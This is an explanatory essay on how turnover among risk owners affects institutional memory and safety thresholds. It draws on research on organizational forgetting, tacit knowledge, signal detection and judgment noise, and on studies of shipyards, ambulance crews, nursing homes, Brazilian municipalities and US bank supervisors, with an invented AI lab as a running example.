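# How turnover among risk leaders affects institutional memory and safety thresholds

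## What does a risk owner do, and what can be lost when one leaves?

Organizations that run dangerous technology usually name someone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These decisions include whether a space agency may fly a rocket with a known fault, how large a loss a bank could survive, and whether an AI company's new model needs stronger safeguards before release. Such decisions recur for years, often after the people who first made them have left. A successor takes over the title, files and authority, but may never learn the reasons for the predecessor's decisions and may read the same evidence differently. Leadership churn means frequent change of the people in these posts, including vacancies and interim appointments. How much harm it does depends largely on what the departing person knew and whether that knowledge remains elsewhere in the organization.

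### Who accepts the risk

*Risk Owner*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, gives the 2009 international standard's definition of a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". Managing a risk can mean anything from buying insurance to replacing a valve. In a go/no-go decision, which is a choice to launch, release, approve, continue or stop, the risk owner is more narrowly the named person or panel with authority to accept the risk or stop the activity. A launch manager weighs the open faults on a rocket and gives or withholds consent to fly. A bank's chief risk officer measures how much the bank could lose, sets limits for its traders and lenders, and in some banks can veto a deal. The head of safety at an AI lab judges whether test results show that a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and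 recommends or decides whether the company may release it.

A job title doesn't reliably show whether someone owns a risk, because one title can cover several tasks. Advising on a risk means measuring it and recommending a response. Accepting it means deciding, with authority, that the activity may go ahead, and answering for the outcome. Overseeing the acceptance means checking that the right person accepted the risk on adequate grounds, which is work for a board, an auditor or a regulator. Open Exam Prep's *Risk and Control Ownership*, study material for information security managers, strictly separates advice from acceptance, with the security manager advising and reporting and a senior business leader accepting the risk. It also describes the Three Lines Model, in which business units own risks, risk and compliance staff oversee them, and internal auditors provide assurance. Actual jobs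 don't always divide so clearly. A chief risk officer who can only recommend belongs to the risk function (the part of an organization that measures risks, sets limits and advises on or makes acceptance decisions) but doesn't own the risk. If the same officer can veto large deals, they partly own it.

What an organization loses when someone leaves depends on that person's role. If an adviser leaves, the next analysis may be weaker, but the person who accepted the risk can usually still explain the decision. The analysis stays on file if the person who accepted the risk leaves, but knowledge of how they weighed it may be lost. When a head of safety both runs the tests and rules on the results, their departure removes both the analyst and the person who can explain the decision.

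Training material for risk managers tends to insist on a single owner for each risk. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, for instance, advises against assigning a risk to a department because doing so lets people avoid ownership. This is sound advice about accountability, but the more fully one person owns a decision, the more of its history can be lost when that person leaves. A panel keeps some of that history, as long as its members do not all leave at once.

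### Why a written threshold still needs judgment

Even with a written limit, someone has to make a threshold judgment, which means deciding whether the evidence shows that a system has reached that limit. A competent successor may therefore apply the same clear rule differently.

Suppose an AI lab's safety policy contains a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The lab must add these safeguards once a model can complete a certain hazardous laboratory procedure in at least half of its attempts. In testing, the model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, or 45 percent, which is below the threshold. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would, by chance, succeed 9 or fewer times in about 41 percent of such tests. If the model instead succeeded in 90 of 200 attempts, the corresponding chance would be about 9 percent. More testing can't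 reduce the uncertainty to zero, and it delays the release, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

The rule's drafters also did not specify whether testers may give the model a search engine, or whether a procedure with one step missing counts as a success. And the lab will want exceptions, perhaps to let fifty outside researchers use the model before the new safeguards are ready. A policy can permit exceptions in general, but to judge whether a new request resembles the last one, a risk owner needs to know why the lab granted the last one, and the policy often doesn't include that reason.

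### Where an organization keeps its past

Institutional memory is what an organization can still use from its past, whether it is held in people, records, routines or structure. Much of the later literature starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. Their definition, which Fiedler and Welpe quote in *How do organizations remember?* (2010), covers information kept from an organization's history that "can be brought to bear on present decisions", so it excludes a report that nobody can find.

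*A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) summarizes the six places where Walsh and Ungson said organizational memory is stored, five inside the organization and one outside it. Individuals hold recollections, beliefs and values. Culture holds shared language, symbols and stories, such as one about a launch that nearly went wrong. Routines, which Walsh and Ungson called "transformations", hold past lessons as procedures and rules. For example, a checklist may contain a step that exists only because of an old accident. Structure holds lessons as roles, such as a permanent seat for the safety team at release meetings. The workplace holds some memory too, since its layout affects who overhears whom. Outside archives include the knowledge of partners, consultants, competitors and former employees.

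When a risk owner leaves, the organization loses only the knowledge held by that person. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (2019), from the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, explains that the rest can remain because people share what they learn while solving problems, so part of the knowledge no longer depends on any one of them. Procedures seem to help mainly where they lead people to write things down. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people in multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe and found that standardized procedures were linked to organizational memory only through the codifying of information. The respondents rated their own firms at a single point in time, so the survey cannot establish causation.

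Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, criticize the 1991 list for leaving out internal files and databases, which they take to be an oversight, and point out that Walsh and Ungson cited no empirical studies. They themselves spent 18 months observing a company's telephone helpline for staff. In the opening exchanges of one call about an eye-care benefit, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a scrap of paper. Most of her mental work was knowing which of these to use. The same is plausibly true of risk owners, so when one leaves, the organization can lose the knowledge of which database to consult even if it keeps all the databases.

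People also seem to prefer asking colleagues to looking things up. *Effective Stakeholder Knowledge Sharing for Effective Organizational Memory* (Robinson and Ensign, 2009) reports a 2000 survey by Fernando Olivera in which 88 percent of office workers rated colleagues in their own office as effective or very effective sources of knowledge, compared with 55 percent for company intranets. Search tools have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed. A different objection is to the idea that memory is a set of containers. *Organizational Memory Studies* (Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues) describes a growing body of research that treats remembering as something groups do together, by retelling and disputing the past. On that view, a successor who finds an old approval on file still depends on colleagues to learn whether it is a good example to follow or a bad decision that happened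 to cause no harm.

### What nobody wrote down, and what resists writing

Tacit knowledge is know-how that someone uses but has not written down, or cannot fully write down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that no knowledge can be wholly explicit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins says he thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than necessary, and divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

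Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body; the publisher's description of Collins's 2010 book at Chicago Reference gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living and working in a group, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community of people who bake and eat bread. Threshold judgments also involve collective knowledge, since safety staff learn partly from one another how much irregularity in a test result is tolerable.

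Most of what risk owners carry in their heads is probably relational knowledge, which could in principle be written down. Collins first encountered the problem of unwritten knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they lacked was relational, and until somebody wrote it down, they had to spend time with people who had it.

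### One departure, item by item

Suppose that the head of safety at the invented lab resigns. Three things that this person knows bear on the next release.

In March the model had scored 14 out of 20, well over the limit. The head of safety discounted that result because the test instructions had accidentally contained part of the answer, and the repeat test produced the 9 out of 20. The file contains both scores and the note "March run invalid". About a dozen testers regularly raise objections, and one of them gave correct warnings before two earlier releases. Finally, the fifty outside researchers have access under an exception that the head of safety meant to end once a new monitoring system was running, but the approval form had no space for an end date.

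| What the head of safety knows | Where it sits | What survives the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Why the March result did not count | The head of safety's memory, and that of the engineers who repeated the test; a bare note on file | The scores and the note; the reason only while those engineers stay |
| Whose warnings proved right | The memory of the head of safety and a few colleagues | Nothing on paper; colleagues may pass it on if the successor asks |
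| When the exception should end | The head of safety's memory alone | The researchers' access, through routine; not the condition attached to it |

Without the reason for the March decision, a successor sees only a failing score that somebody overruled, and may either reopen a settled question or conclude that the lab can ignore bad scores. Without the track record, the successor cannot tell which of twelve objections deserves the most attention. Knowing whose warnings to trust is a type of what researchers call transactive memory, which Foroughi and colleagues describe as a group's map of who knows what. Managers have good reasons not to write this knowledge down, since a ranking of whose warnings deserve attention would insult the people ranked lower.

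The exception is the most troubling of the three because its loss is hard to notice. The access system still admits the researchers every morning, but without the limit that came with their permission, and no gap in the records prompts anyone to ask about it.

In Collins's terms, this knowledge is largely relational, and half a page of notes would have covered most of it. But it is hard to know what to write down, because the head of safety has known these things for so long that they no longer seem worth mentioning. The lab's shared sense of what a worrying result looks like would be much harder to record, but a single resignation threatens it less because the remaining testers have it too. It is in serious danger only if the team leaves with its leader, or if a successor from outside makes decisions alone before having worked with the testers for long.

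### Rotation, resignation, dismissal and vacancy

The way a post changes hands affects how much of the predecessor's knowledge the successor can recover. In a planned rotation, the organization knows the date in advance, can train the successor, and can still call the predecessor afterwards. The best-known evidence that people can rotate quickly through dangerous work without disaster comes from high-reliability organizations.

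A high-reliability organization runs hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents. Research on them began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Earlier studies had concluded that most complex, hazardous systems would eventually fail badly. The Berkeley group chose three that seemed to be exceptions: air traffic control, a California electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Because the researchers picked these cases for their success, the cases can show that reliability is possible under given conditions, but not how common it is.

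*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that aircraft carriers replaced half of their officers each year and almost the whole crew about every forty months. Manuals did not explain the ships' performance, since they recorded known errors and gave little guidance on how to make the whole system run well. Long-serving chief petty officers carried much of the know-how from ship to ship, many officers had served on other carriers, and replacements arrived continually, so someone aboard could always teach them. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. Their evidence comes from careful observation, not accident counts. An important difference from a bank or an AI lab is that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations,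 so the authority to stop never rested with one post-holder.

A resignation gives less warning. The person may be willing to answer questions for a while, but may also join a competitor and owe it confidentiality. Walsh and Ungson would count this person as an outside archive. Florescu and Ispas object, reasonably, that an outside source belongs to an organization's memory only if the organization can reach it when needed. A risk owner who resigns in protest at a decision also takes away the best account of the arguments against it.

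Florescu and Ispas consider it almost impossible to recover a dismissed person's knowledge and use it in later decisions. The employer may cut off access the same day, and neither side much wants to talk.

Any of these exits can leave the post vacant, which makes the loss worse because there is no successor to take a handover while the predecessor is still available. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* warns that risks without an owner may go unnoticed. Whether the activity continues during the vacancy depends on the organization's rules. If a launch or release needs the risk owner's signature, it has to wait until someone fills the post or is appointed as a stand-in. If the risk owner only has a right to object, the work continues as though that person had reviewed the evidence and agreed.

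## How fast does an organization forget when people leave?

When the invented lab's head of safety resigned, the lab lost three particular facts. To estimate how fast organizations lose knowledge in general, researchers need work that people repeat thousands of times and that leaves a measurable result. Risk decisions are too rare for that, so the best estimates come from places such as shipyards and ambulance services, where experience measurably speeds up the work.

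### The forgetting model

Research on forgetting starts from the learning curve, the observation that the more of something an organization has made, the less time or labor the next one takes. In its simplest form the curve counts every unit ever produced, so knowledge can only grow. The standard forgetting model adds one number, the retained share, which is the fraction of last month's knowledge that still helps this month:

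knowledge now = retained share × knowledge last month + new experience

New experience is usually a count, such as ships finished or emergencies attended. With a monthly retained share of 1, the organization forgets nothing. At 0.75, it loses a quarter of its stock of experience every month, so after a year without new experience about 3 percent remains (0.75^12). At 0.95, about 54 percent remains after the same period.

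If an organization keeps working, its stock of experience settles at the level where each month's new experience replaces that month's loss. That level is one month's experience divided by one minus the share retained each month, or four months' worth at a retained share of 0.75 and twenty months' worth at 0.95. A yard that retains a low share is in effect working from its last few months of experience, however long it has been open.

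Researchers can't observe knowledge directly, so they estimate the share retained by finding the value that best fits the recorded labor hours or minutes. If they leave out something else that slowed the work, its effect can appear in the estimate as forgetting. The model also treats all experience as interchangeable. That may be tolerable for shipbuilding, but a safety panel probably learns more from one near miss than from ten uneventful approvals, and loses more when the people who lived through the near miss leave.

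### Two answers from the same shipyards

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used production data from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. It found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, so the total number of ships a yard had built greatly overstated how much of its learning lasted. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes a summary that puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 percent of its knowledge left after a year.

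Argote and colleagues found that turnover did not contribute significantly to the yards' loss of know-how, after accounting for the rates at which yards hired and lost workers. Supervisors may have held most of the know-how, or it may have been in the yards' layout and routines. Hiring and departure rates may also be too crude to show the effect of departures.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from primary sources at the US National Archives and found that rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier researchers had reported and "may well be zero".

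Two features of the new analysis help to explain the gap. First, the richer records allowed Thompson to control for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switches to a more difficult vessel, each ship takes longer, and a model that omits the switch will count the slowdown as lost knowledge. Second, Thompson tried other shapes for the learning curve. Productivity levels off when forgetting offsets new learning, but also when workers run out of things to learn. A model that assumes learning continues at the same proportional rate with every extra ship rules out the second cause, so it can only attribute the levelling off to forgetting.

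It is unclear how slow the forgetting was. The summary in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month, which leaves roughly half to two-thirds of the knowledge after a year. A later paper on ambulance crews cites him for 35 percent left after a year, or a loss of about 8 percent a month. The two rates differ from each other and from zero, possibly because different versions of the learning curve gave different answers. Both are well below the original estimate.

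Research on aircraft production has raised the same doubt. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by economists including Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and so knew what happened on the assembly line when production slowed. Their study, *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, concluded that earlier work had overstated forgetting, because leaving out variables can produce large but spurious forgetting rates. Simpler explanations fitted the data at least as well.

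### Ambulance crews and the cost of a departure

Measuring the effect of departures requires knowing who left and how much experience they had. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, reconstructed individual paramedics' experience from about 613,000 ambulance runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, all for trauma such as car crashes, falls and assaults. They then examined performance on the runs from 2001 onward. They measured it by out-of-hospital time, which starts when the crew is alerted and ends when the patient reaches the hospital. This averaged 36 minutes, and shorter times are better for patients with the same injuries and treatment.

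Ambulances suit the question because dispatchers send whichever unit is near and free, regardless of the crew's experience. Experienced and inexperienced crews should therefore face similar cases, and the records largely confirmed this. As a check, David and Brachet also ran their model on the time between the emergency call and the alert to the crew, which paramedics cannot influence, and found no learning or forgetting.

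David and Brachet first treated each ambulance company as a single stock of experience, as the shipyard studies had done, and found that it retained about 70 percent per quarter, which leaves about a quarter of the stock after a year. When they separated people who had stayed from people who had left, they found that the stayers' experience kept 77 percent of its value each quarter and the leavers' kept 37 percent. Over a year, these rates leave about 35 percent of a stayer's past experience and 2 percent of a leaver's. Skill decay therefore removed 23 percentage points a quarter, and departure removed another 40 for those who left. After allowing for what newcomers contribute, David and Brachet attribute 62 percent of the forgetting to turnover and 38 percent to skill decay.

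The two-to-one ratio is less firm than it appears, because the two effects were nearly equal before David and Brachet adjusted for procedures, patients, injuries and timing. But the direction is the same in every version of the analysis that compares each area with itself over time, and it differs from the shipyard result.

David and Brachet have a good explanation for that difference. Replacing a veteran adds as much to a company's turnover rate as replacing a recent recruit, but the company loses far more experience. When they added hiring and departure rates to their model and compared each area with itself, the rates had almost no relationship to performance, even though the individual records showed a large loss. The shipyard result is therefore weak evidence that departures did no harm. An annual turnover figure for a bank's risk department or a lab's safety team has the same weakness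 unless it comes with details of who left.

They also compare their estimate with yearly figures from other industries, including those from a 1995 study of pizza franchises and a 2000 study of an aircraft manufacturer. Converted to monthly shares, the estimates vary widely.

| Work | Left after a year without new experience | Equivalent monthly retained share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
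| Pizza franchises | About 5% | 0.78 | David and Brachet, citing the 1995 study |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 3–14% | 0.75–0.85 | Summary in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* |
| Ambulance companies | About 24% | 0.89 | David and Brachet |
| Liberty ships, 2007 re-estimate | 35% | 0.92 | David and Brachet, citing Thompson |
| The same re-estimate | 48–69% | 0.94–0.97 | Summary in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* |
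| The same re-estimate | Possibly everything | Possibly 1 | Thompson |
| Aircraft manufacturer | About 60% | 0.96 | David and Brachet, citing the 2000 study |

No single row in this table is a reliable estimate for a safety committee, but the spread suggests that how fast an organization forgets depends heavily on the type of work. The aircraft critique also applies to some of these figures.

Two smaller results from Mississippi are relevant to people who rarely make major decisions. Each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma run added about a second to the next one. Experience with medical emergencies, such as strokes and cardiac arrests, did little to speed up trauma runs. A risk owner who makes four major decisions a year also has long gaps between them, and experience in a neighboring field may be a poorer substitute than it looks on a résumé. This is only an analogy, since treating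 crash victims quickly differs greatly from judging test results.

The effect per run was also modest. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience delivered patients about 40 seconds sooner. David and Brachet caution against applying their findings to joint production, and most launch or release decisions are joint work. Turnover may harm that work differently. In a large consumer electronics manufacturer's supply chain, Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) found that turnover weakened knowledge sharing and relationships between coworkers on the assembly line, which made coordination harder. A safety team could suffer in the same way even if every departing member left perfect notes. Written procedures should still offset some of the loss, because newcomers can read them and veterans can refresh their memories with them.

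### When the leader changes

Paramedics and shipbuilders do the work themselves, while leaders mostly affect results through other people. If a leader's knowledge matters, losing it should affect the performance of the staff who stay.

Some evidence comes from nursing homes. *Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (Castle, 2001) combined a survey of 420 homes with official survey and certification data from 1999. On average, 43 percent of administrators left in a year. If every administrator faced those odds each year, fewer than one in five would remain after three years. In homes that belonged to chains, higher turnover was associated with more pressure ulcers, catheters, use of psychoactive drugs and official findings of deficient care. Independent homes showed a similar pattern, along with more use of physical restraints.

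Pressure ulcers are closer than labor hours per ship to what a risk owner is supposed to prevent, but the study's design can't establish that changing the administrator caused them. A shortage of nurses may both worsen care and exhaust administrators, or owners may dismiss an administrator because care was already bad. Castle adjusted for other differences between homes, but only those recorded in the data, and calls the evidence preliminary. The study also measures the quality of daily care, which an administrator can manage badly without ever misjudging a safety limit.

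Later researchers had much better data on turnover. RevCycleIntelligence's *High Nursing Home Staff Turnover Yields Poorer Care Quality* reports on a study that used payroll records from 13,826 homes between 2017 and 2019. The study measured turnover as the share of work done by people hired in the previous 90 days, which averaged 15 percent for nursing staff and 11.6 percent for administrators. This measure is useful for risk posts too because, unlike a count of departures, it shows how much of the decision-making is done by new people at a given time.

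Stronger evidence of cause and effect comes from Brazilian local government. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with those where it had narrowly won. When a few votes decide an election, the two groups should be alike in almost everything except who governs next. A sudden difference in services between them is therefore good evidence that the change of party caused it. This method, regression discontinuity, fails if parties can manipulate close results, but a test in the online appendix found no sign of that.

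In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same three economists found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher where the governing party had changed, with the hiring concentrated in the first few months. Municipal schools in those places replaced more of their headmasters and teachers, and their test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th or 48th percentile, which is small for one child but noticeable across a school system. Schools in the same places that the municipality did not control showed no such effect, so a general disturbance after the election is unlikely to explain the decline. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor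 computational differences.

However, the study's causal claim is about the combined effect of several changes. The mayor, the headmasters and many teachers changed together, and a new party may also have changed school policy, so the study cannot isolate the effect of losing a leader. Its outcome is also less like a risk decision than the nursing home outcomes are, since a test score reflects months of ordinary teaching and a go/no-go decision may depend on one meeting. The closest parallel is a new chief executive who replaces both the head of safety and much of the team.

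In Brazil's municipal schools, the losses from turnover outweighed any gains, though turnover could have helped. In slides from 2018, Akhtari and colleagues weighed the possible benefit of breaking up an entrenched bureaucracy against the loss of general and organization-specific know-how. The organization theorist James March built a model in which moderate turnover improves an organization's knowledge.

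The damage can also begin before anyone leaves. Toral's *Turnover*, which also uses close elections, argues that staff reshuffles and weaker services start as soon as the results come out, while the outgoing government is still in office. Similarly, a risk owner with a known leaving date may still have the formal authority to stop a release but less influence over colleagues who expect to answer to someone else soon.

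### How a committee loses its past

The forgetting model describes averages, which suit a shipyard with thousands of workers. Risk decisions often rest with one person or a small panel, so a single departure can remove a large share of the memory at once. For these groups, it is more useful to calculate the chance that nobody who remembers is left.

Suppose a safety committee has eight members on one-year terms, and each has a 50 percent chance of reappointment every year, independently of the others. Each member then has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³) of still being there after three years, and the chance that all eight have left is about 34 percent ((1 − 0.125)⁸). If the chance of reappointment is 80 percent, each member has a 51 percent chance of lasting three years, and the chance that all eight have left falls to about 0.3 percent. On average, about four of the original members remain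 after three years in the second case, compared with one in the first.

Much of this protection depends on members leaving independently. If a new chief executive reappoints or replaces the whole committee at once, it is no safer than a single post-holder. With the same 50 percent rate, the chance that nobody remains after three years rises from 34 to 87.5 percent, and with the 80 percent rate it rises from 0.3 to about 49 percent. An orderly rotation can be just as bad. If the four longest-serving members step down every year, half the committee stays each time, but nobody from three years ago remains.

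Not every member knows the history of every decision. If only two of the eight worked through an exception three years ago, the chance that neither is still on the committee is about 77 percent at the lower reappointment rate. At the higher rate, where a loss of institutional memory seemed almost impossible, the chance is still about 24 percent.

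## Why do different people draw the same safety line in different places?

A successor who inherits a complete file and colleagues who remember every case in it may still decide differently from their predecessor. People who know the same facts can require different amounts of evidence before they stop something, and some people judge the evidence better than others. A new risk owner may differ from the previous one in either or both of these ways, and each difference needs a different remedy.

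### Strictness and skill

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make decisions from unclear evidence. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to judge whether a blip is an aircraft or random interference, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s. The theory assumes that dangerous and harmless cases sometimes look alike. A risk owner can therefore err by approving a dangerous system or by blocking a safe one. Without better evidence or more skill, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

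Suppose the invented AI lab combines each new model's test results into one score, the evidence of danger. Scores for safe models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for dangerous models follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of 1.5. The two curves overlap, so a score of 1.0 could come from either group.

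A risk owner's decision criterion is the strength of evidence at which they switch from go to no-go. Discrimination is how well they tell dangerous cases from safe ones, wherever the criterion lies. In this example, discrimination is the gap between the two means.

Adams, the head of safety who resigned, blocks a model that scores 0.75 or above, halfway between the average scores of safe and dangerous models. A dangerous model gets past Adams if it scores more than 0.75 standard deviations below the dangerous average, which happens about 23 percent of the time. Adams also blocks about 23 percent of safe models. Baker reads the tests equally well but blocks a model only at 1.25 or above. Clark lacks Adams's experience with the tests, so dangerous models stand out less to Clark, and the gap between the two averages shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0.

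| Risk owner | Gap between means | Criterion | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| Baker | 1.5 | 1.25 | 40% | 11% |
| Clark, with a criterion midway between the means | 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Clark, with Adams's criterion | 1.0 | 0.75 | 40% | 23% |
| Clark, approving no more dangerous models than Adams did | 1.0 | 0.25 | 23% | 40% |

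If a model scores 1.0, Adams blocks it and Baker approves it, though neither has misread the score. That score is about 1.5 times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, this one has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each error would be. Adams's criterion minimizes expected harm if approving a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, and Baker's does if it is about four times as bad. They would disagree on 12 percent of safe models and 17 percent of dangerous ones. A safety policy that doesn't state this ratio of harms leaves each risk owner to supply one, probably without noticing.

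Clark's problem is different, because changing the criterion can't make up for the lost skill. To let through as few dangerous models as Adams did, Clark would have to block 40 percent of the safe ones.

If Clark has kept Adams's criterion, Clark and Baker both approve 40 percent of dangerous models, so a lab that counts only those approvals can't tell them apart. The difference matters because an agreement about where to draw the line would bring Baker back to Adams's decisions, while Clark needs practice or expert help. To distinguish them, the lab also needs to know how many safe models each of them blocked. Each error rate shows how far the criterion lies from one of the means, and the two distances add up to the gap between the means. Baker's distances are 0.25 and 1.25, which give a gap of 1.5, the same as Adams's, so Baker has moved the line but lost no skill. In practice, a lab seldom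 learns whether a model it blocked was safe.

### Level noise and pattern noise

Evidence rarely comes as a single number, and people also differ in which parts of it worry them. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call unwanted variability in professional judgments "noise". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman distinguishes bias, which is the average error, from noise, which is how much the errors vary.

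Level noise is variation in people's average strictness, as with Baker's higher criterion. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Sunstein illustrates it in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) with two imaginary judges who decide disability claims. One is reluctant to grant benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and the other has the opposite tendency. The two could grant the same share of claims overall and still disagree about many claimants.

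At the lab, one model might do alarmingly well on a chemistry test and poorly on a hacking test, while another does the reverse. A risk owner who mainly fears chemical weapons blocks only the first model, and one who mainly fears cyberattacks blocks only the second. Their approval rates are identical, so someone comparing only those rates would not see that a change of risk owner had reversed both decisions. If one owner's fears match the real dangers more closely, that owner also discriminates better between dangerous and safe models.

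The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* reports that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise. Part of pattern noise is stable and comes from lasting differences between people. The rest is occasion noise, such as the effect of a bad mood, which makes one person's judgments vary from day to day. Replacing a risk owner brings in a new set of stable differences, but occasion noise is present even without turnover.

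A well-known example comes from an insurance company. As Kahneman recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the company wrote realistic cases like those its specialists handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters each priced them. The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. For example, quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by $5,500, which is 55 percent of their $10,000 average.

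*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports an audit that found a median difference of 55 percent between underwriters' prices. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43 percent. When 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10 percent. The article presents the underwriters' prices as an example of pattern noise, but the 55 percent must include level noise too, since some underwriters may charge more for everything. It also doesn't mean that 55 percent of go/no-go decisions would flip, because two people can differ widely about how large a risk is and still agree that it falls on the same side of the line.

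Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise shows up only in statistics, never in a single judgment, so a noise audit needs a group of people who do interchangeable work. A lab with one head of safety has no such group. Even with a large group, the results may be hard to interpret. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulated people who take advice from algorithms and concluded that a group's overall noise does not split neatly into individual sources.

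### One post, several lines

A customer can discover differences among fifty underwriters working side by side by asking for two quotes, but differences between people who hold a post one after another only appear over years. Suppose that Adams, Baker and a third head of safety, Davis, who shares Adams's criterion, each serve for two years, and that each faces a model that scores 1.0. Under the same written policy, the lab blocks the first model, approves the second and blocks the third. Staff who see only the decisions may look for a reason, such as better tests or pressure from management, when only the decision-maker changed.

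The timing of a change in the safety line gives some clue to its cause. A shift at a handover suggests a difference between the two leaders, while a shift during one leader's tenure may come from normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

Strict and lenient risk owners often can't balance each other over time. Developers whose model Adams blocked can submit it again under Baker. If the lab then publishes the model for anyone to download, Davis can't recall it. When approvals are permanent and refusals are temporary, the most lenient person to hold the post has the most influence over what ends up in use. The strictest has more influence when an approval needs regular renewal, as with some operating licenses, because one refusal can stop the activity.

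### Banks with alternating supervisors

To measure how much the decision depends on who makes it, researchers need different people to judge the same case on a schedule unrelated to its condition. A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork accidentally came close to creating these conditions in American bank supervision. It let state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Each examination ends in a rating on the same scale, CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and summarizes a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

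*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. A fixed schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank next, so a bank in trouble was no more likely to get a federal exam. Federal supervisors were still clearly stricter, by about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. They issued 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a 3 or worse, the ratings that signal concern. State supervisors issued 55 percent of the upgrades.

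The average rating therefore moved back and forth. It worsened by about 0.07 points at a bank's first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed. These changes are small for a five-point scale because most examinations leave the rating unchanged. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, the component that leaves examiners the most discretion.

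The banks responded to whichever supervisor was in charge. Under federal supervision they reported more overdue loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some measures, including profits and bad loans, began to change in the two quarters before federal supervisors arrived, so banks seem to have prepared for stricter supervision. This probably made the measured gap smaller than the real one.

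These results are consistent with supervisors using different criteria, but their skill may also have differed. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests they gave more weight to the harm strictness could do to the local economy. Supervisors were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and fewer trained staff, which could make it harder to tell weak banks from sound ones. The researchers found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

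The evidence leans toward the stricter line being the better one. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40 percent more likely to later become "problem banks", rated 4 or 5, even after the economists accounted for the banks' earlier ratings. But lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random, and a weak local economy could produce both lenient ratings and failing banks. The economists also point out that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero, since an economy needs some risk-taking. In their 2013 manuscript, they wrote that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote that it "may" do so.

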